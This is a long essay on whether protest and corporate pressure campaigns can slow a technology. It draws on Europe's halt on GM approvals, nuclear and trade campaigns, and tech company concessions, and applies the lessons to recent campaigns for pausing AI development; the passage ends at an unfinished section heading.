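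In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. This destroyed much of the public's trust in officials who said that food was safe, though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Late that year, American soybeans and maize began arriving in European ports with unlabelled GM varieties mixed in. Only about 2% of the American soybean harvest was modified, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, but more than half of processed foods contained soy, so shoppers could not easily avoid modified soy. Greenpeace responded with its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The news dominated the headlines for more than a week and made people uneasy about biotechnology in general.

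Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. In 1998 Monsanto, the American company that sold most of the seeds, spent $1.6 million on advertising in Britain and France to try to reverse the trend. Opposition kept growing in both countries while the advertisements ran.

Supermarkets gave in to the campaign against genetically modified (GM) food before most governments did. The British frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in early 1998. In February 1999, GM food led the British news for more than a week after a group of scientists defended Arpad Pusztai, a researcher who had lost his job for saying on television that GM food could be harmful. Every major British supermarket then promised to remove GM ingredients from its own brands, and in March several European chains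 began working together to find GM-free supplies. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman considers the structure of the industry a main reason for the campaign's success. Supermarkets had little to gain from GM soy and could lose customers by selling it, so campaigners could put pressure on them without having to persuade Monsanto.

A 1990 European law let a country provisionally ban an approved GM product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous. Austria and Luxembourg used it to ban a type of maize in early 1997, and France and Greece used it to ban types of rapeseed in 1998. On 24 and 25 June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's weighted voting system, and 26 were enough to stop a decision. The European Commission had the legal power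 to approve products when ministers could not agree, but did not use it.

The EU stopped approving new GM products for about five and a half years. It approved the last one before the halt in October 1998, according to *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (Wüger, 2006), and Seifert says the halt lasted until May 2004. *The so-called 'moratorium' on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products* (Lieberman and Gray, 2006) also dates it from 1998 to 2004. The World Trade Organization found a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, but its panel assessed only the period up to the panel's own creation (USTR, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*). Charlie Harrison, who studied this campaign for a summer research fellowship in 2023, gave a shorter period than these legal and academic accounts, from 1999 to 2002.

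The campaign therefore moved very quickly once it had public attention. The last approval came about two years after the first shipments, and the five governments made their declaration 39 months after the BSE announcement.

### The twenty years before

*Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces the opposition back much earlier, to a small group of American activists and academics in the mid-1970s. For two decades they had little money, no powerful allies and hardly any followers. They spent the time working out their objections to the technology, including who would own it and who would bear the risks. Schurman and Munro argue that the movement of the 1990s could not have existed without this work.

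This is hard to test, and the American experience suggests that early preparation was not enough. The movement began in the United States, yet more than half of American soybeans were genetically modified by the end of the 1990s. In 1996 Europe had the advantage of strong organisations ready to take up the issue. Greenpeace had professional staff and offices across the continent, Friends of the Earth had a lobbying office in Brussels, and Green parties had seats in several parliaments. Campaigners had built most of this to fight nuclear power, whaling and pollution.

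That is good news for people who expect powerful AI soon, because an AI group can't build another Greenpeace in three years, but it might persuade a trade union, a church or a consumer association to take up its cause. Crowd size also mattered less than one might expect. Harrison found no anti-GM demonstrations in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists got coverage with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes.

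The victory was limited, however. American farmers went on planting GM crops, and European farmers went on feeding imported GM soy to their animals. In 2010 Asda dropped its promise to sell only eggs and poultry from birds fed without GM crops, and Morrisons followed in 2012. The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* reports no noticeable reaction from customers. Surveys cited in *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* show that reluctance about GM food in Europe fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019. But Europe still grows almost no GM crops, and a result that began to fade after ten years would be more than enough for someone who wants to delay AI by five.

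### What trigger events can do

The GM case suggests that an event can trigger opposition to a technology without involving that technology or hurting anyone, as the cloning of Dolly the sheep did. Harrison concludes that AI campaigners may not need a disaster, and that a symbolic event, such as a strike by safety researchers, could be enough.

News of BSE and Dolly reached every country in Europe at about the same time, so the countries' responses can be roughly compared. In Italy, Dolly started a national debate that soon spread to food. In Greece and Ireland, the first field trials of GM crops set off the controversy. But Finland and Portugal never had a comparable controversy, and Spain began growing GM maize commercially in 1998. Seifert concludes that such events lead to mobilisation only where local conditions are right.

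Even an incident directly involving the technology can fail to change policy. American activists discovered that the food supply contained StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. Product recalls cost companies millions of dollars, but the American government never faced nearly as much pressure as European governments did.

A prepared movement can win quickly after a disaster, as Germany's anti-nuclear movement did in 2011. It had campaigned for three decades, and a government that included the Green party, which had opposed nuclear power since its foundation, had already planned a gradual phase-out. Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the life of the reactors in 2010, but she suspended that extension within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. By the summer, parliament had voted to close every plant by 2022. The last reactors closed in April 2023, almost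 twelve years after the vote.

Historians also identify trigger events after they know what happened. Nobody counts the food scares and scientific announcements that led to nothing, so AI campaigners can't use these cases to estimate how likely the next shocking event is to produce a movement. The release of ChatGPT made many more people aware of AI, but Harrison found little sign that it had changed their attitudes toward AI by late 2023.

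### Two faster campaigns

President Kennedy announced in 1963 that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. The next year, the government tested public tolerance of sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months, and roughly a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. In March 1967 the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. By 1970 more than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups were lobbying against the aircraft. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against funding further work.

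The campaign had taken four years. Its effect is uncertain because the project was also over budget and had serious technical problems, but the vote was close enough that the campaign could have decided it by changing the minds of three senators. Opponents had a great advantage because the government was paying most of the development costs, so Congress could stop the aircraft by not approving more money. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, though airlines only ever flew fourteen.

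The nuclear freeze movement grew even faster. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that year voters in nine states approved a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour in May 1983.

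But there was no freeze. The Senate rejected the idea, new American missiles arrived in Europe that November, and in 1984 President Reagan won 49 states. The movement seems to have had more influence on how Reagan approached the Soviet Union. He had suggested that Moscow was manipulating the protesters, but later told opponents of nuclear war that he was with them. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that, if arms control remained a heated issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. The first major treaty followed in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power. It abolished one class of missiles but let both countries keep making other nuclear weapons. The freeze campaign had taken two years to become a mass movement, and the treaty came seven years after the campaign began.

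### The Luddites

In 1811 English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines that they blamed for low pay and unemployment. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised wages for a time. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812 and sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

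*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) groups the Luddites with the Swing rioters, farm labourers who attacked threshing machines from 1830, and says that such revolts often had only brief direct effects. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought the farm labourers' attacks had a longer effect, because threshing machines did not come back in the same numbers for years. Many farmers had gained little from the machines and were not eager to replace them, whereas mill owners could make a fortune from power looms. The Luddites also had no vote and few allies in Parliament, and they faced a government at war with Napoleon.

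### Harrison's estimates

For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome. He defined protest broadly, to include open letters and advocacy. His estimate for the European halt on GM crops was 30 to 50 points, which means that if the chance of a halt would otherwise have been 20%, protest raised it to between 50% and 70%.

| Outcome | Points added by protest |
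|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight, 2021 | 30–60 |
| European halt on GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, 1970s | 5–25 |
| Arms treaties after Reagan's change of approach | 5–15 |
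| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These estimates are Harrison's personal judgements. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the GM case and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. Reagan never accepted a nuclear freeze, so the estimate for that campaign makes sense only if it refers to his general turn towards arms control. Harrison gave no figure for the supersonic airliner because he thought cost and engineering problems might have mattered more than the campaign against it.

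A commenter found a mistake in Harrison's original method. He had subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100%, because the event had happened. But an event can happen without having been certain. If protest raised the chance from 40% to 60%, it added 20 points, but the original method would have given 60. Harrison changed his definition after the criticism, but it's unclear how thoroughly he rethought each number.

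He also looked for cases in which a society had restrained a technology and people had protested against it. Cases chosen this way can't show how often protest works, because they leave out most of the failures. Another commenter described a bias in the other direction, which is that once a society has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume it was doomed anyway and forget the protesters.

Some readers objected to the examples. Scientists generally consider approved GM food safe, so Europe's halt may have done more harm than good, and Harrison agreed that Europe had regulated it too strictly. This shows that a successful campaign can be wrong about the danger, though it doesn't undermine the claim that protest works. Some also objected that none of the industries involved would have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not see the technologies as vital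 to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that German energy companies had stood to make about €73 billion from keeping their reactors open longer, and that some of Reagan's advisers had opposed arms control on security grounds.

I would not rely much on any single estimate, but the pattern across them is plausible. Harrison credits protest with much more influence over national decisions than over international agreements.

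### How well the comparison fits AI

GM food offered shoppers almost no benefit, and they could easily refuse it. Europeans were much more accepting of biotechnology that might help them. In a 1999 survey reported by Allum, Bauer and colleagues in *Biotechnology and the European public*, they widely opposed GM food but continued to support medical biotechnology. AI looks more like medical biotechnology, since hundreds of millions of people already choose to use it. Harrison answers that a pause on training new models would let people keep the ones they have. That is true, but they would still give up the benefits they hope for from the next models, including new drugs.

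GM crops also had almost no military value. Nuclear weapons are more like AI in this respect, and campaigns against them have a weaker record. The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve a freeze, and Harrison thinks protest added at most 15 percentage points to the chance that Kazakhstan would disarm.

Harrison's view of the money involved is now out of date. Monsanto was worth about $25 billion in 1999. In 2023 Harrison valued Anthropic at about $5 billion and thought AI companies were probably lobbying no harder than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 worth roughly $1.75 trillion. American biotechnology companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future alone claims to have raised as much.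 Harrison had warned that this could change quickly, and the change removes one of his main reasons for optimism.

Political support has moved the other way. Harrison thought the greatest obstacle to a pause was that AI campaigners lacked allies in power, whereas Green parties sat in the French and German governments during the GM dispute. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar's party, the Democrats, takes control of both houses of Congress in January, but many of its members do not support a pause, and President Trump could veto one. AI campaigners' allies can now propose a law, but they can't stop an approval by themselves as the GM campaigners' allies could.

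A country could also keep GM food out of its own shops whatever its neighbours did. Similarly, a government can keep chatbots out of its schools without a treaty, but it can't protect its citizens this way from a dangerous system built abroad. Harrison argues that the United States could still impose a temporary pause alone because of its control over advanced chips. This is more realistic than a pause imposed by a small country such as Belgium, but campaigners would have to win in the country where the GM movement failed.

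The quick victories over GM crops and the supersonic airliner were also alike in that officials only had to withhold an approval or a budget, whereas the nuclear freeze required two governments to stop what they were already doing. An American company does not need a licence to train a more powerful AI model, and investors provide most of its money, so a campaign for a pause has to win a new law or agreement. Campaigners who need results within two or three years have a better chance where a company still needs permission, as it does to build a data centre or connect one to the grid.

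## What pressure has won from technology companies

Company executives can cancel a product or turn down a contract in an afternoon, without waiting for a new law, which makes companies attractive targets for campaigners who have little time. Technology companies have given in to public pressure several times, once within hours, but usually over things that mattered little to their business.

### How a corporate campaign works

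Animal welfare groups have developed a routine for corporate campaigns, which they have used most against the caging of hens. They first choose a target, usually a restaurant chain or food manufacturer that has a brand to protect and spends only a small part of its budget on eggs. They settle on a demand that the company can meet and outsiders can check, such as buying only cage-free eggs by a certain date. Then they write to the company privately and offer to meet. A company that agrees to the demand at this point avoids bad publicity, and many do agree, especially if they have just seen the same group embarrass a competitor.

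If the company refuses, the campaigners go public. They may start with emails and social media posts, then move on to protests outside restaurants, advertisements near the head office and appeals to investors. They try to hold some tactics back so that executives expect the pressure to grow. When the company gives in, it publishes a pledge with a deadline, and the campaigners stop at once, because otherwise their next target would have no reason to settle. They then have to check, often for years, that the company keeps its promise.

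McDonald's promised in September 2015 to buy only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years. Well over a hundred American food companies made similar promises within about a year. McDonald's finished switching its American restaurants around the end of 2023, more than eight years after the pledge.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign for cage-free eggs, reported in 2023 that companies had kept about 89% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. That is a high rate for voluntary promises, but the count comes from the campaigners, and many of the largest American pledges weren't due until 2025. The supermarket chain Kroger promised in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025, but later replaced this with a goal of about 70% by 2030. State laws also helped. California has required eggs sold in shops to be cage-free since 2022, so producers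 would have built some of the new cage-free barns without any pledges.

An AI campaign could copy most of this routine but would struggle with the monitoring. An auditor can check a barn for cages, but outsiders have no comparable way to see which models a company is training or using internally. The method is therefore better suited to demands such as publishing safety tests before each release than to promises to slow down research.

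### Two products that privacy campaigners stopped

In April 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced MarketPlace: Households, a set of compact discs for making mailing lists. A small business could search for all the single parents within two miles of its shop and print their names on labels. The $695 product covered 120 million people in 80 million households, according to The Christian Science Monitor (1990).

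Privacy campaigners wanted Lotus to withdraw MarketPlace: Households, and they spread the word partly by email, which was still a novelty. By January 1991, more than 30,000 people had asked Lotus to remove their names, according to Garfinkel's *New Privacy Threats*. Some customers threatened to stop buying 1-2-3, the company's flagship spreadsheet. On 23 January, nine months after the product was announced and before it went on sale, Lotus and Equifax cancelled it. Lotus also stopped shipping a companion product that listed businesses, TELECOM Digest reported.

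Lotus's president said the companies could not ignore "the volume and tenor of concerns" from consumers (Los Angeles Times' *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991)). Quirk's, a market research magazine, reported that the companies also blamed the unexpected cost of fully addressing privacy, so the campaign had made the product more expensive as well as less popular. But businesses could already buy the same information in other forms, and Garfinkel pointed out that for each database that made the news, dozens escaped attention. American data brokers now sell far more detailed profiles than Lotus had planned to.

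The chipmaker Intel gave way much faster. In January 1999 it said that every Pentium III processor would carry a serial number that websites could request. Owners could switch the feature off, but it would turn back on at every restart. On 25 January privacy groups announced a boycott, with a "Big Brother Inside" logo that parodied "Intel Inside". Within hours Intel promised software that would disable the number permanently, and said that new chips would come with the feature off (Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*).

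The boycott can't have cost Intel many sales in an afternoon, so the company must have been reacting to publicity or to politicians. The week before, Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, had asked it to reconsider. The organisers called the concession inadequate because the number was still in the chip and websites could refuse entry to anyone who didn't reveal it.

They got the rest of what they wanted fifteen months later, when Intel left the number out of its next generation of chips. *Intel Nixes Chip-Tracking ID* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an unnamed Intel source as saying that the expected gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Intel officially denied that privacy groups had caused the decision. The feature had already failed to attract users. *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000) reports Microsoft's statement that it had never used the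 number and knew of no software company that had.

Intel said that newer technologies, including those promoted by an industry security alliance, would do the job better. That alliance developed security chips that each have a unique key, and most Windows computers now contain one. Websites can't read the key as easily as they could have read Intel's number, so the campaigners achieved something lasting, but individual machines can still be identified.

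### Google leaves military work and returns

AI campaigners often cite Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed a contract to work on it in September 2017. In spring 2018, employees wrote to their chief executive asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. The letter became public in early April, and on 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. More than 4,000 employees had signed the letter and at least a dozen had resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Firstpost reports 4,600 signatures and 13 resignations. The signatories made up about one in twenty employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

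The staff didn't get everything they had asked for. In Greene (2018), *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, the head of the cloud business said that Google honoured its contracts and would complete the existing one. But the company went further than dropping a single project by publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and healthcare.

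After Google left Maven, the data analysis company Palantir took over as the main contractor, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used a Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The protest changed which company supplied the software and may have delayed the programme, but did not stop it.

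Google then returned to military work in stages. It received a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 and removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025 (The Next Web). Google explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was a global competition to lead it. The change came weeks into President Trump's second term (Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)). On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work while its own researchers protested (Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)).

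Waging Nonviolence presented Maven as proof of what coordinated dissent can do, in an article published after Google had dropped its pledge. Google gave up little by making the pledge in 2018, when its AI had limited military uses, and abandoned it six years and eight months later, as those uses became valuable. A promise that holds only while AI systems are weak would be of little help to campaigners worried about much stronger ones, however many years it lasts, even if they expect transformative AI within five years.

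Quiet persuasion did no better in 2026. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the classified deal. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, wrote to the chief executive and drafted limits for government contracts. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody evaluated the draft. This is only his account of a dispute he lost, but it doesn't support the idea that Google would have listened if its staff had been more discreet.

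### Amazon and police facial recognition

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups demanded that Amazon stop selling Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to the police. Some Amazon employees also objected that year, arguing that the technology's racial bias could worsen police violence, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Amazon defended the product for two years.

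On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and enormous protests against police violence followed. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year (Access Now, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, 2020). Few people had marched over facial recognition, but Amazon wanted to distance itself from the police that week, and campaigners had spent two years publicising a demand that it could grant immediately. This is the best example among technology companies of a prepared group benefiting from a trigger event.

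Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass suitable rules. With no meaningful law passed by the following May (AI Business (2021)), Amazon extended the halt indefinitely (ACLU (2021)). It gave no reason for the extension, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021).

The halt covered only police use of Rekognition to match faces, and the software can also identify objects. In January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use it to search images and video for things such as weapons. Police forces could still buy face-matching software from specialist companies such as Clearview AI.

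### The Facebook advertising boycott

A week after Amazon's announcement, civil rights organisations asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for all of July 2020. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, made ten demands, including independent audits of hate speech on the site and a senior executive responsible for civil rights. More than 1,000 advertisers joined, and some of the world's largest, such as Unilever, paused their spending. On 26 June Facebook's shares fell by about 8%, which took roughly $56 billion off the company's value. The same day, nine days into the campaign, Mark Zuckerberg announced tighter rules on hateful advertisements and labels for some posts by politicians.

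The boycott had little visible effect on Facebook's sales. In the first three weeks of July its advertising revenue was about 10% higher than a year earlier, about the same growth as in the previous quarter. Between July and September its total revenue was $21.5 billion, up 22%. Sales might have grown even faster without the boycott, since the pandemic was pushing shoppers online, but any loss was too small to threaten the company. Facebook had millions of advertisers, most of them small businesses, and the hundred biggest brought in only about 16% of its revenue. In the Montgomery bus boycott, by contrast, the boycotters had been most of the bus company's customers.

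Facebook agreed to an outside audit, banned Holocaust denial that October and hired a vice-president for civil rights in January 2021. Its shares had recovered within weeks, so these later steps probably had more to do with reputation than money. Many of the changes to its rules didn't last. In January 2025 the company, by then called Meta, ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

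### Israeli military contracts

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees who feared that it would help the Israeli military asked both companies to withdraw. In April 2024, some of them held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people, Google fired about fifty workers, and the contract continued.

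Google had less room to give way over Nimbus than over Maven. The Nimbus contract does not allow Google or Amazon to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google could leave Maven by letting an eighteen-month contract run out, but leaving Nimbus early would have meant breaking an agreement with a government.

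Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, tried for months to get her team to discuss Nimbus, but a senior manager refused to put it on a meeting's agenda. She resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with Israel and the United States (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She then criticised Google publicly, despite having signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Within weeks, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticised it. This did not directly help Palestinians, but it removed a serious legal risk for employees who want to speak out after leaving, including about AI safety.

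Microsoft made a larger concession. In 2024 a group of its workers began campaigning to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two of them that October after they held a vigil at its headquarters, and fired others in 2025 after they interrupted company events and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with two other news outlets, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut off some of the cloud storage and AI services it had been selling to Israel's defence ministry.

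Smith said the company's review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The workers had protested for more than a year without this result, so the journalists probably deserve more of the credit, though the protests had already put the company under pressure when the story came out. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. According to The Guardian, the intelligence unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

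### Evidence from larger samples

Campaigners know these seven cases because they were famous, and most became famous because a company gave way. Nobody keeps a list of the petitions that technology companies ignored. Researchers have studied larger samples, but those covered American companies of all kinds.

In a 2007 study of protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, Brayden King and Sarah Soule compared each company's share price around the time of a protest with the price expected from movements in the wider market. They found that protests lowered share prices by up to about 1%. Prices fell further when a protest got more media coverage, and when it concerned workers or consumers, on whom companies depend. They fell less when the company had already been in the news a lot, which King and Soule thought was because investors had plenty of other information and so learned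 less from the protesters.

Executives may wait out a fall in the share price without conceding anything. In a second study, published in 2008, King examined which boycotts won concessions, using those that major American newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede if the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and if their sales or reputation had already been declining. Most of the boycotts won nothing, and the success rate for all boycotts must be lower still, because the sample leaves out those that went unreported.

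The technology cases mostly fit these findings. Intel gave in after a burst of bad publicity and before it could have lost much money. Facebook's reputation had been suffering since 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. But its sales were growing, and it met only some of the boycotters' demands.

### When companies give way

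The concessions look less impressive given how little they cost the companies. Google's Maven contract was initially worth no more than about $15 million, according to reports at the time, when Alphabet's annual revenue was about $111 billion.

| Case | Time to first concession | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Lotus MarketPlace | 9 months | A product not yet on sale |
| Intel's serial number | Hours | A feature with few users |
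| Google and Maven | About 2 months after the letter became public | Renewal of a small contract |
| Amazon's Rekognition | 2 years | Face matching for police |
| Facebook boycott | 9 days | Some of its rules on content |
| Microsoft and Israel | More than a year | Some services to one customer |
| Google and Nimbus | None on the contract by late 2026 | Nothing |

None of these companies gave up a core product. That is a bad sign for campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, because AI has become much more important to the companies since Maven, and it is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Asking those two to stop training better models is more like asking Facebook to stop selling advertisements than asking Intel to switch off a serial number. Faster progress makes them harder to persuade, since each new model is worth more and a company that pauses falls behind sooner.

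Google's staff had influence in 2018 partly because the company was competing for the few people who could build AI systems, and some of them were willing to leave. In 2026 around a thousand employees signed a letter against the classified Pentagon deal, but the deal went ahead. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened workers and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that after Maven, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff had used to organise.

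Still, automation has not yet removed the need for top researchers, and even at Anthropic people remain involved in the research that Claude leads. Employees who could slow a project by resigning today may not be able to in two years. This is one of the clearer ways fast progress favours acting now, but it applies to a few thousand employees, not the public.

The effect of publicity is harder to predict. AI companies are already among the most heavily covered businesses, so King and Soule's results suggest that investors would take little notice of one more protest. But King's later study suggests that a company is easier to influence when its reputation is already falling, and public concern about AI has been growing. A campaign that reveals something new is likely to do better than one that repeats a familiar complaint. Microsoft's staff had objected to its Israeli contracts for over a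 year, but the company changed course only when reporters described how one military customer was using its servers.

Pressure also works better when a company has a substitute to sell. British supermarkets could replace genetically modified soy with ordinary soy and keep their customers, and restaurants can serve the same breakfast with cage-free eggs. An AI company that stopped developing new models would have no equally attractive product to offer instead. Progress might eventually provide one if safer models become just as capable, but campaigners can't count on that happening in time.

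Customers, by contrast, have more alternatives than they used to. Someone unhappy with one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, which makes a boycott much easier than giving up Facebook was for a small business. But competition also lets a rival take over whatever the target gives up. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to keep limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI and xAI accepted the wording, and so did Google, which could then point out that other companies had done the same.

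Campaigners who can press only one company therefore have reason to ask for something that a competitor can't undo. Palantir could replace Google on Maven, but no rival could undo Google's promise to let former British employees speak. Demands to publish safety tests and protect whistleblowers are similar. A company gives up much less by meeting them than it would by agreeing to a pause, and outsiders can check fairly quickly whether it has kept its word.

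## Protests and boycotts aimed at AI companies

PauseAI made a demand of this kind in 2025. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and 15 other companies had promised to assess their most powerful models for severe risks and to be open about the results. In March 2025, Google released a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public without publishing a safety report. It published a six-page document about three weeks later and a longer one at the end of April. PauseAI called this a broken promise and held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London offices that summer. A few dozen people came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter.

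Google said it had kept its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety document the same day, which is roughly what PauseAI had wanted. But journalists and researchers had been making the same complaint since the spring, so nobody can say how much the protest contributed. Publishing on time also required little sacrifice from Google.

The hunger strikers of September 2025 asked for much more. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and called on the company to stop building more powerful systems. A few days later Michael Trazzi began his strike outside DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading developers did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week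 for medical reasons, and the other two lasted longer.

Neither company conceded anything. The following January, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country took part, and he said he thought so. This was close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but Hassabis made it four months later in answer to a hypothetical question, and DeepMind did not change its releases.

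### How many people came

Trazzi then helped to organise Stop the AI Race, a campaign that asks each leading developer to commit to pausing if its rivals do too. The condition is meant to answer the objection that a company pausing alone would only lose its place to a competitor. The campaign marched in San Francisco in March and July 2026. Hunter (2026) reported in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* that "hundreds" of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the July march.

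| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful | A pause |
| Summer 2025 | DeepMind, London | A few dozen | Keep the promise on safety reports |
| February 2026 | March past four company offices, London | About 300 at its peak | Slow down |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred | A pause if rivals also pause |
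| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Hundreds | A pause if rivals also pause |
| October 2026 | Walkout in about 50 cities | About two dozen outside OpenAI | A freeze while Congress writes rules |

The London march was several times larger than the protest at DeepMind eight months earlier. Organisers counted 500 people over the whole day, including those who came only to the discussion afterwards. AI had improved a great deal in between, but PauseAI had also found a partner. Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, helped to organise the march and wants citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI. Marchers told Transformer about water use, stolen artwork and the loss of creative jobs as well as extinction. When the reporter asked some of them about that week's big AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, they hadn't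 been following it, so news about AI companies probably didn't bring them to the march.

The October walkout is a harder test of whether faster progress brings out more people, because it followed an alarming month. In September Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The post got over 28 million views, according to *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, quoted Hubinger on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, which also lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and the Women's March.

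KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, some with signs about data centres' water use. The turnout can't be fairly compared with that of the Saturday march in July, because this protest was on a Tuesday and people who might have travelled to one large protest could attend one nearer home. If every city had matched San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. That would be a record for an AI protest, but tiny for a coalition that includes a national nurses' union.

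Protest turnout and the speed of AI progress have both increased since 2023, but the two have not moved closely together. Alliances seem to have contributed at least as much to the growth in turnout as AI progress has. Irreplaceable could organise protests in 50 cities only two months after it formed because its founders came from climate groups, civil rights organisations and unions.

### OpenAI's restructuring

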